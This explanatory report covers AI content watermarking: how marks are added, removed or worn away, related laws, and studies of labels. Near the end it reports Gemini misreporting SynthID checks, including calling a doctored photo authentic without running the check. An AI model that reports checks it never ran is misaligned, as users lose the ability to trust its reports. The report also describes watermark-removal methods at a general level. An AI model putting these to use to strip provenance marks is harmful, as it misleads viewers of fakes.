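According to the paper's abstract, 8% of the 50 systems label deep fakes adequately, compared with the 18% that use a visible watermark. The difference seems to come from five systems that let users remove the logo, three through a paid plan and two through an option in the app. Only four of the 50 put a logo on every picture with no way to turn it off.

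The researchers may have missed some marks, which would make marking look rarer than it was. A company could have used a hidden watermark without disclosing it. A few systems also had no download button, so the researchers had to save those images another way and may have lost metadata. But the gap in marking between companies running their own models and everyone else is too wide for a few missed marks to explain.

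The same model could produce marked or unmarked images depending on who ran it. Stability AI's website added a hidden watermark, while three Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face produced images with no detectable mark. Mistral's chatbot attached C2PA data to images from a Black Forest Labs model, but the Hugging Face page for one of that company's models attached nothing. The service running the model added the marks, so a new service built on the same model could omit them.

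Since then, the companies that already marked their images have added more marks. Google has added C2PA data to Gemini's images, OpenAI has added SynthID to ChatGPT's, and Roboin reports that Grok, which had only plain metadata in the study, now uses C2PA. The researchers found no logo on Gemini's images, so the star was not yet standard. These changes don't cover the smaller apps, which produced most of the unmarked images in the study. Only a new test could show whether the European rules have changed those apps' behaviour.

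### Marks in models that people run themselves

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a mark before the user receives the picture, but with an open-weight model, the user runs every step. If the hidden watermark comes from a separate program that runs after the generator, the user can skip that program without the developer seeing it, and the picture never gets a mark.

A mark in the starting noise is no harder to avoid. SERUM, for example, works only if whoever runs the model adds a secret pattern to that noise, and someone running it on their own computer can use ordinary random noise instead.

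The remaining option is to build the mark into the model's weights, so that the user has no separate marking step to skip. Kociszewski and colleagues describe one such method, Stable Signature, in which the developer retrains the image generator's decoder to mark everything it produces. But the decoder is a separate part of the model, and a user who has a compatible decoder that doesn't add the mark, perhaps from an earlier release, can swap it in. Regeneration also removes Stable Signature's mark.

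A developer could in principle mark an open-weight model's output by training the model on marked images. The model would learn the mark along with everything else, so no single part would contain it. Kociszewski and colleagues report that SERUM's mark remains detectable in the output of models that other people train on SERUM-marked images. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite work from 2021 that also hid marks in training images and detected them in the generated ones. However, further training on unmarked images might gradually remove such a mark.

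Researchers have measured that kind of wear in language models too. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that a watermark added as a fixed adjustment to the model's last layer is easy to find and delete in many open models, because they normally have no such adjustment there. Other methods train the model to imitate a second model that watermarks its text, which spreads the mark through the weights.

Even a mark spread through the weights fades when somebody fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it a little further for a new purpose. *OpenMarkX* reports these detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate:

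| Further training steps | *OpenMarkX* method | Best of the earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 | 37% | 23% |

After 1,500 steps, the detector still flags marked text about seven times as often as unmarked text, but it misses nearly two thirds of the marked text. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a similar test with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Its researchers trained marked copies of Meta's language model Llama 2 on up to about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. All four watermarks weakened, including one called Unremovable, and the *OpenStamp* mark held up best.

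Those tests imitate an attacker who wants to remove the mark, but people often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons. *OpenStamp* also covers training a model to follow instructions, and cites earlier work in which the mark stayed strong in general text but weakened in answers to instructions. A company could therefore accidentally lose the watermark from the text its customers read. Image models may behave differently, but people also fine-tune them, for example to draw in one artist's style.

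A mark in the weights could still help if removing it took more effort than most people would make. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that nearly all the smaller services that named their model used one from a handful of developers, mainly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. App makers now have to add a mark themselves, but if those developers built in one that was hard to bypass, app makers would have to work to remove it. Hugging Face could also require marks on the models it hosts. But developers can't recall the unmarked models people have already downloaded, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect image generation at home to become easier as models shrink.

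### What happens to demand for removal tools

Charging for unmarked images probably increases demand for removal tools. A Sora user who disliked the logo could pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro or use a free removal website, and the website was the easy choice for someone who wanted only a few clean clips. Google's free setting should reduce that demand. Android Authority expected it to save regular users a manual step, and Roboin told readers that they no longer needed outside tools to remove the star.

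Some demand for logo removal will remain. The setting doesn't help someone who finds a marked picture online and wants to repost it without the star, because only the person who made the picture could have turned it off. It also doesn't help users in China, where Google keeps the logo and sellers already offer removal tools for a few yuan.

Turning off the logo does not remove SynthID or the C2PA data. People who want a picture from Gemini or ChatGPT without those marks, perhaps because these models follow prompts more closely or draw more convincing faces, still need a removal tool. People satisfied with an open-weight model can avoid both marks from the start. Their pictures never go through a remover, so they also lack the traces that Goonatilake and Ateniese found in cleaned pictures.

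## Laws on marking AI content and on removing the marks

The European Union, China and California now require AI companies to mark the images their generators make. China also bans maliciously removing the marks or supplying tools to do so. In the EU and the United States, erasing a logo or regenerating a picture to remove a mark is usually legal, although publishing the result may be illegal.

### Companies that make generators

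Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to put machine-readable marks on the images, video, audio and text it generates, so that they can be detected as AI-made. It doesn't require a logo. Google could therefore make Gemini's star optional in August 2026, as long as the machine-readable marks stayed. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in.

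Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) described a plan to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) treats that transition as available once the rules applied. Nobody has to add marks to images published before 2 August. According to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

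The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. It doesn't specify a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a list of edits that a mark must survive. A code of practice is meant to turn these requirements into practical measures. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026).

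The code is voluntary and has two sections, one on marking and detection by providers and one on labelling by people who publish AI content. A company can sign either section but can't choose among the commitments inside it. The Commission planned to list the first signatories before 2 August, and companies can still join or withdraw. The signatures depend on the Commission finding the code adequate. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance in another way, may have to compare its own measures with the code's, and may get more questions from regulators, so the code could become a benchmark even for companies outside it.

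Makers of AI models and suppliers of watermarking technology can also sign the code, but it does not bind removal websites. A signatory can strengthen its marks and forbid its customers to remove them, and a customer who removes them anyway breaks a contract with the company.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers revised it through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The original law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, while the new version covers any generator that the public can use in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). It therefore applies to the small image apps that produced most of the unmarked pictures in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

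These companies must put a "latent disclosure", a mark for software to read, in images, video and audio. The mark must contain the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The companies must also offer a free tool for checking the mark. The law doesn't cover text, so Claude's text watermark is a response to European rules, not California's.

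SB 1000 also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports the argument by the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from. Becker's worry is reasonable, but it also applies to hidden marks, since people may take a check that finds no mark as proof that a picture is real.

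California's standard for durability sounds stricter than Europe's. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. Metadata alone could hardly meet that standard, because a screenshot removes it and a company could add a hidden watermark. It is less clear whether SynthID meets it. Ordinary regeneration removed SynthID in the tests by Cao and colleagues, while SERUM's mark usually survived, so a regulator could argue that a stronger mark was feasible. Google could answer that a mark like SERUM's has to be added during generation and might need a different detector for each model. This argument should be stronger in Europe, where the law takes cost into account, than in California, where the wording mentions only feasibility.

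Becker acknowledged in June that some marks can't yet withstand file compression, added noise or a deliberate attack. The legislature still kept the strict wording, so the law's effect will depend largely on how courts interpret "technically feasible".

China requires more than either. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add both an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit one in the file's metadata, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime among the companies that took steps to comply.

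Article 9 allows a provider to supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. OCPL (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, reports that some companies sell output without a watermark as a premium service, and that some services aimed at foreign users add no watermark by default. A Chinese customer can therefore legally get a picture without a visible label, but posting it without declaring it as AI-made is still a violation.

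### People who publish AI images

The EU puts the duty to label on deployers, who use an AI system for professional purposes. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says they must clearly label deep fakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The AI Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

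Removing the hidden watermark doesn't end this duty. A company that uses a generator to make a fake picture of a politician at a flooded station has to label it, but a private person who makes the same picture as a joke doesn't. The Act defines a deep fake as something that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so an image of an invented station might fall outside the definition if nobody presents it as a real place.

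China's rules require anyone who publishes AI content through an online service, including ordinary users, to declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms do much of the enforcing. According to Red Hot Cyber, they can show an undeclared post to fewer people, delete it or ban the account, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has also suspended users' earnings. The Southern Metropolis Daily reporters tested this enforcement by posting jewellery pictures without declaring them, and the platforms missed every picture that had been through a removal tool.

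California's AI Transparency Act does not require ordinary users to label the AI images they post or to keep the AI company's mark on them. Other laws, such as those on fraud or impersonation, can still apply to how the images are used.

### Platforms that host the images

China requires platforms to sort AI content by the strength of the evidence. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, content is "possibly" AI-generated if it has no implicit label but the user reports it as AI-made. It is "suspected" if there is neither an implicit label nor a user report, but the platform finds a visible label or other evidence. The platform must also write its conclusion into the metadata.

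A platform can therefore still class a picture as "suspected" when the uploader has deleted the metadata and declared nothing, but only if it looks for other evidence. OCPL found platforms unreliable at this. Unlabelled AI videos kept circulating after several enforcement campaigns, and platforms wrongly flagged some people's own work as AI-made. Stricter detection would catch more pictures whose marks have been removed, but it would also wrongly flag more people's own work.

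Starting on 1 January 2027, California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies to social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging platforms with more than two million monthly users. They must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users about it and let them inspect it. As far as technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly removing it.

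That last rule targets what all eight platforms did to The Washington Post's Sora video. A platform that converts every upload with software it wrote would struggle to claim it doesn't know the record disappears. It could argue that keeping the record isn't feasible, but the C2PA standard already allows a platform to sign a new record for the converted copy.

A second bill, AB 2713, extended the rule to files that people download from a platform. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, platforms don't have to keep or display personal information. The documentary filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario would therefore have some protection if the platform chose not to keep or display it.

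The bill's history shows a conflict between keeping records and protecting copyright. The 2025 law let platforms comply by offering a download of the picture with its record attached. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), copyright owners worried that this would help pirates. The committee proposed offering the record by itself instead, in a format that people can't easily attach to an unrelated picture, to guard against forged marks.

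*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, advertised a new law "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". This is most likely AB 2713, which binds platforms and not the public. It may not cover most hidden watermarks, because SB 1000 now defines provenance data as information in a format that follows, or works with, a widely adopted standard. C2PA metadata fits that definition, but a company's private watermark may not. A platform whose compression damages such a watermark might therefore not break any rule.

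TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. One violation lasting a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a company the size of Meta. The total could be far larger if a court counted every stripped file as a separate violation. Users whose records disappeared can't sue, because only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can.

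The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule for platforms that merely host AI images. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms may have to mark deep fakes prominently as one measure against serious risks on their services.

### People who remove marks or supply the tools

The table shows how each law treats people who remove the marks from AI images they made themselves, and people who supply the removal tools.

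| Law | Removing the marks | Supplying a tool |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Illegal if malicious | Illegal if it serves malicious removal |
| EU AI Act | Legal, but professionals must still label deep fakes | Legal, but an AI tool may have to mark its own output |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Legal | Legal, but an AI tool may have to mark its own output |
| Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act | Almost always outside the law | No ban on tools |

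Article 10 of China's measures forbids organisations and individuals to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. The ban on forging also covers putting a false AI label on a genuine photograph.

The measures don't define "maliciously". A person who crops a picture to fit a post presumably isn't malicious, and neither is a researcher who publishes an attack so that others can build better watermarks. The sellers on China's second-hand marketplaces are a clearer case of malice, because they promised buyers that treated pictures would get past the platforms' checks. A general photo editor that can also paint over a caption falls in between, and a regulator would probably look at how the company advertises it.

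Article 10 of China's labeling measures sets no penalties of its own. Loeb & Loeb explains that internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under existing laws. The measures are based partly on China's Cybersecurity Law, according to AGORA's unofficial translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

Enforcement has so far done little to reduce supply. Regulators began a campaign in spring 2026, but reporters could still buy removal tools in June. OCPL called the trade "thriving" at about the same time. The ban may still keep larger companies from selling removal openly, which a count of small sellers wouldn't show.

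Neither Article 50 of the EU's AI Act nor California's Act bans removing marks. But both could apply to some removal tools, because a tool that inpaints or regenerates a picture is an AI system that produces images, and its supplier might therefore have to mark its output. A tool that complied would replace another company's mark with its own, which would make it hard to sell to people who want unmarked images.

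A supplier in Europe could rely on the exception for tools that don't substantially alter the input. Regeneration changes nearly every pixel value but little of what the picture shows, so it's arguable whether the exception applies. California exempts "minor modifications", which in the June version of the bill included cropping, resizing and colour changes, but not filling in part of a picture. The list also included "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". A supplier might argue that regeneration is denoising, though the phrase seems to be about sound. A program that only deletes metadata would fall outside both laws, since it doesn't need AI.

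### Why section 1202 rarely covers an AI label

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act has banned a related kind of removal since 1998. It protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, author, copyright owner and terms of use. Nobody may intentionally remove this information without the authority of the copyright owner or the law if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement. An injured party can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation.

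Section 1202 fits a stock agency's logo well, because the logo can identify who licenses the photograph, and people often erase it to use the photograph without paying. The label "AI-generated" names no author or owner. A C2PA record that names Gemini identifies the tool, much as a photograph's metadata identifies the camera. If the record also names a human creator, though, section 1202 could protect that part.

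An AI-generated image may also have no copyright to infringe. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the US Copyright Office's position is that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of the output. A person who adds enough creative work of their own can own the copyright in that contribution, but that person is often the one who wants the mark removed, and people can't infringe their own copyright.

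Proving the required knowledge is difficult even for genuine photographs. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software had stripped the metadata from their pictures of houses. A federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not shown that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the missing metadata would lead to infringement or hide it, rather than just that it could. Proof is even harder for an AI fake, because somebody who removes the label to fool voters intends to deceive them about where the picture came from, which isn't copyright infringement.

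Section 1202 is most useful when somebody takes another person's work. Suppose a photographer uses AI to edit her own photo of a flood, and the C2PA record names her. A company that strips the record and sells the photo as its own may well be liable, because the record identified her and removing it helps hide the copying. The same company could strip the AI label from a fully AI-generated picture without violating section 1202.

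Section 1202 also doesn't ban removal tools. Section 1201 bans some tools for getting around technical protection, but only if the protection controls access to a work or guards the owner's rights in it. An AI watermark doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a picture.

### Foreign websites and open-source projects

China's Article 10 is the clearest basis for action against a removal website, but Chinese regulators have little power over an owner who lives abroad. They can block the site inside China and order Chinese app stores and marketplaces to drop it. These measures don't help people elsewhere who see images with the marks removed.

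The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that offer AI systems in the EU, and California's Act applies to any generator that the public can use in the state, including foreign ones. These rules matter most for large companies with local offices, revenue and customers to lose, which an anonymous removal site doesn't have. Even if a regulator established that such a site should mark its own output, the regulator would still have to find the owner and then get a foreign court or a hosting company to cooperate.

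Open-source code is even harder to withdraw, because anyone can keep a copy. The laws differ widely in how they would treat Guillaume Meyer's removal program, which he released in Paris. Article 10 could apply to someone who published the same program in China, if regulators judged that it served malicious removal. The AI Act has no such ban, even though Meyer was responding to a watermark that Anthropic had announced to comply with the Act. California's Act doesn't cover text, so it would apply, at most, to the part of the program that regenerates images.

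The EU's AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the duty in Article 50 to mark AI-generated content. The developer of a free image generator therefore has the same duty to mark as a company that charges for one.

California will try to regulate open-source generators through the sites that host them. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers the code or weights of an AI generator to Californians may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could affect Hugging Face, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found three Stable Diffusion models whose images had no detectable mark. It might also affect GitHub if a removal project counts as an image generator. Enforcing the rule against hosts is more practical than suing each developer, because hosts are easy to find and have money. But the rule leaves open whether a model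 complies if it comes with a marking program that the user can skip.

The rules for people who modify a model are weaker. A company that learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system. If the licensee does neither, the company must report it to the attorney general. But Morrison Foerster notes that the company doesn't have to monitor its licensees. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't identify the people who download it, so the 72-hour deadline will rarely apply.

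## What a removable watermark can and cannot prevent

Few of these laws affect a person who erases a mark at home. A mark's usefulness therefore depends on who has the picture and how much effort they will put into removing the mark. Someone who reposts the picture of the flooded station because it looks dramatic, a shop that wants customers and someone trying to start a panic have very different reasons to remove the same marks.

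### Who has a reason to remove a mark

People who repost AI images carelessly have no reason to remove the watermark. They take a screenshot or press a share button, so the watermark only has to survive ordinary handling. In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the picture's hidden watermark survived the screenshots, and the fact-checking site Snopes used it to confirm that AI had made the picture. Gizmodo described a similar success in November 2025 with viral pictures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

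In both cases the pictures had gone viral before anyone checked them, so the mark helped settle the argument but didn't prevent it. The Sora protest videos drew millions of views with their logos in place, even though viewers can see a logo without running a check. Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* describes a video in which an invented protester confesses to violence. People shared it as real despite its AI labels.

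People who want clicks or sales lose engagement if an AI label stays on. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School, in which almost 700 people saw posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was the same whatever the label said. The "AI-generated" label cut emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and by about 27 points for factual ones.

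Removal takes these people little time or money. Rubinson and Chomnalez erased a Sora logo in about four minutes for free, and the Chinese marketplace tools cost a few yuan. Somebody who posts a hundred clips a day might not bother, since four minutes each comes to nearly seven hours, though a program could automate the work. Security specialist Rachel Tobac told 404 Media that marks still work on less persistent people who churn out AI clips but won't stop dedicated bad actors. Platforms could make removal more inconvenient by checking for hidden watermarks, because many of the cheapest tools only delete metadata or paint over a logo.

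The Copenhagen figures probably overstate what a seller loses in practice, because many real labels are easy to miss. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, cites Meta's own figures as showing that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. (More people may have read a label without clicking on it.)

A determined deceiver may need only one convincing picture and can spend hours on it. They can regenerate the picture to remove the watermark, check the result with a public detector, and try again, or they can start with an open-weight model that adds no watermark. For them, a watermark mainly means extra work and a chance to make a mistake, such as erasing Gemini's visible star but forgetting the hidden SynthID watermark. The McConnell picture still had its hidden watermark, so if its maker meant to deceive people, some deceivers may not be very determined. Nobody knows what share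 of deceivers are this careless, because fact-checkers mostly write about the fakes they catch.

### What a viewer can infer from a missing mark

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 images online are AI-made, that 60% of those still carry a mark the viewer can check, and that no real photograph carries one. That leaves 120 AI images among 820 unmarked ones, or about 15%. In general, if a share $q$ of all images are AI-made and a share $m$ of those still carry a mark, the AI-made share of unmarked images is

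$$\frac{q(1-m)}{1-qm}.$$

| AI images that still carry a mark | Unmarked AI images per 1,000 images | All unmarked images | AI-made share of unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 715 | 2% |
| 60% | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| 5% | 285 | 985 | 29% |

If 60% of AI-made pictures still carry their watermark, finding no watermark in a randomly chosen picture lowers the chance that it is AI-made from 30% to 15%. If only 5% still carry one, finding no watermark hardly changes that chance.

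But the 15% is an average over everybody's pictures, and deceivers are more likely than other people to remove the mark. Suppose 10 of the 300 AI images come from deceivers who remove every mark. Those 10 are 1% of all images and 1.2% of the 820 unmarked ones. So an unmarked picture is less likely than the average picture to be AI-made, but slightly more likely to be a deceiver's. Better marking of everyone else's pictures doesn't fix this. In the top row of the table, 10 of the 15 unmarked AI images would be the deceivers'.

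A viewer might think a picture of the flooded station is equally likely to be a real photograph or a careful fake. Finding no watermark should not change that estimate, because neither would have one.

### Asking a chatbot about an unmarked video

Some viewers will ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested this for NewsGuard in *AI Fools Itself*, using 20 Sora videos based on false claims that had already spread online. They erased the logos with a free tool and gave three chatbots both versions of each video. They asked whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

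| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

ChatGPT and Gemini said a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old was real when it was shown without the logo, and cited news sources in support. When videos carried the logo, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence that they were AI-generated and searched harder for fact-checks of the claims. Grok identified one marked video as a broadcast by "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

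Chomnalez and Marchl counted refusals to answer as failures, so these rates include more than wrong answers. But the chatbots rarely said that they couldn't detect AI content: ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. The test also included no genuine videos, which is a bigger limitation. A chatbot that called every video fake would have had a perfect score, so the figures don't show how well these chatbots tell real videos from fake ones. Comparing the two columns is more reliable, since the videos and questions were the same, and suggests that the chatbots depended heavily on the logo.

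A chatbot can also misreport the result of a check for a hidden watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about the same doctored White House photo. Gemini first reported that SynthID had found Google's mark, then called the picture an authentic photograph without running the SynthID check, and finally reported that SynthID showed it was not made with Google's AI. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini was confusing SynthID results within a single chat. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed this, and the site's own tests seemed to confirm it. But anyone who checks a picture with Gemini still has to trust it to run the detector and report the result correctly.

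### Whether labels change what people believe and share

Even when a mark survives and a platform turns it into a label, the label may do little to change viewers' minds. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, containing a misleading AI image with or without a label. In two experiments, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by an average of 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A typical viewer who saw a label would rank at about the 41st percentile of belief among people who saw none.

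In the first experiment, labeling the image AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling it manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label also had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. This may be because people share things for reasons other than believing them, such as finding them funny.

A Canadian study found that labels had even less effect. In *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), 2,472 residents of Canada scrolled through a copy of their own Facebook feed with two AI-generated posts added. Some participants saw no label, some saw a small one, and others had to click away a full-screen warning to see each of the two posts. The small label made no significant difference to whether people believed the posts or would share them. The full-screen warning cut the share of people who remembered seeing one post from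 46% to 39%, and the other from 67% to 43%. People who did see the posts behind the warning believed them and wanted to share them about as much as those who saw no warning.

The two studies probably got different results because Wittenberg and colleagues had people look at a single post and answer questions about it, while the Canadians were scrolling and could easily miss a small label. When Lockhart and Tessono asked whether the labelling had been effective, 39% of people with the small label said yes, the same share as among people who had seen no label. The Canadian test could also have missed an effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations. If its three groups were equal in size, only about 380 people in the unlabelled group remembered the less noticed post. Still, people scroll on real platforms too, so the Canadian test is the better guide to what a small label does there.

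More detailed labels don't seem to help much. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 105 students thought longer labels were clearer but didn't find the images any less believable. Every AI image in the experiment had a label, so it can't show the effect of having a label compared with having none.

Labels can also mislead people, because they indicate where an image came from, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts. Half the posts had AI images and half made true claims, in every combination. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with labels, up from 82.1% without labels.

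But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, people who saw the labels did slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. An old photograph of a flood in another city, posted as news about this station, would get no AI label and might seem more trustworthy as a result.

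In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured this side effect. They showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI images, and labelled three of the six AI images for two thirds of the participants. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. When the researchers analysed unlabelled real and AI images separately, the increase was clear only for real photographs. That would be a benefit, since people should trust real photographs more, but the experiment was too small to rule out a similar increase for unlabelled AI images. The effect may also persist when people understand the labelling. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on credibility warnings in which it did.

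A viewer can also accept a warning and still be influenced. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, studied fake videos of people confessing to crimes or moral offences. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same title, many participants in three experiments, each with 175 to 275 people, still used the confession to judge guilt after a warning that the video was fake.

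Results for text are similar, though they may not carry over to pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made text seem less accurate to British adults but had limited wider effects. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether or not they had an AI label. Labels should matter more for pictures, because a picture of a flood is evidence only if the flood happened, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

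### AI marks on real footage

People can also add AI marks to genuine pictures. In October 2025, Roboin Blog reported that tools for putting Sora's logo on ordinary videos had appeared alongside the removal tools. When the fact-checker Annie Lab (2025) examined a viral video with a Google Veo logo in the corner, it did not treat the logo as proof that the video was AI-generated, because anyone could have added it to authentic footage. It confirmed the video's origin through Google's image search, which described the video as made with Google AI.

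A hidden watermark is harder to forge, but someone who wants to discredit a real photograph may not need to forge one. Retouching a genuine photograph of the flooded station in Gemini gives it a real SynthID watermark. An official blamed for the flood could then post the retouched copy with the result of Gemini's watermark check. This would mislead anyone who follows Gizmodo's advice that if a supposed photo has the watermark, "you know it's not real".

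The liar's dividend is researchers' term for the advantage that liars get from the existence of fakes. A person can exploit it by calling real evidence fake, even without a watermark to point to. Tesla's lawyers, for example, suggested that a real 2016 recording of Elon Musk might be a deepfake, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. Masnick thinks such excuses usually fail. However, a positive result from an official detector would make one more convincing, because it would no longer depend only on the word of the person making it.

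Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested false labels by wrongly marking a third of the human-made photographs shown to one group as "AI-generated". That group judged true claims with human-made photographs about as well as the group with correct labels. But the result averages over all of those photographs, so it could hide an effect on the mislabeled ones. False labels probably do some harm, because correct ones made people doubt true claims.

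When asked which mistake was worse, 301 participants chose a missing label on an AI image, 156 chose a false label on a human-made one, and 426 thought them equally bad. Some people in the researchers' discussion groups expected false labels to do less damage because other pictures of the same event usually exist. One participant objected that this doesn't help when a claim rests on a single image. A claim could easily rest on one leaked photograph or bystander's video, which powerful people may want to discredit.

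### Whether marking does more good than harm

Hany Farid and Rachel Tobac both told 404 Media that easy removal is no reason to stop marking. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum" for a company trying to limit the harm its tools cause. The evidence supports this for marks that people leave in place. SynthID exposed the McConnell picture, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's test did far better when the logo was there. Neither expert claims that marks are enough. Farid expected somebody to release a similar model without safeguards eventually, and people can already make unmarked pictures on their own computers. The case for marking is therefore that it costs a company little and works on pictures from careless people, who probably account for much of the confusion.

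In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) fears that marks and detectors create false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that if the law required a bright red border around every AI image, people would put more trust in deepfakes that lacked one. It expects many such deepfakes because so much of the technology is open source.

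The German experiment allows a rough test of this argument. Labelled images lost about 0.09 points on a 0-to-1 scale of perceived authenticity, and unlabelled ones gained about 0.02. If those figures held for all fakes, labelling more than about 17% of them would lower average belief in fakes. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, Instagram labelled only 14% of AI content, and the other four platforms labelled about a third or more. On average, then, labelling probably does more good than harm on most of the big platforms.

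But the average gives every fake equal weight, however harmful it is. The unlabelled ones will include most of those made by people determined to deceive, and a single fake that sways voters or moves a stock price could outweigh hundreds of labelled jokes. The worry about false confidence is therefore most convincing for the fakes that could do the most harm. It also applies to seals of authenticity, since a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image.

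Masnick objects that watermarks harm honest users most. The marks give people hostile to all AI use a way to accuse anyone who uses it, however lightly. People who want to deceive can remove the marks, so those whose work still carries them are disproportionately people with nothing to hide. He was writing about text, but the Copenhagen experiments suggest that the problem also affects social media posts, since labels reduced engagement with identical content whether or not it could deceive anyone.

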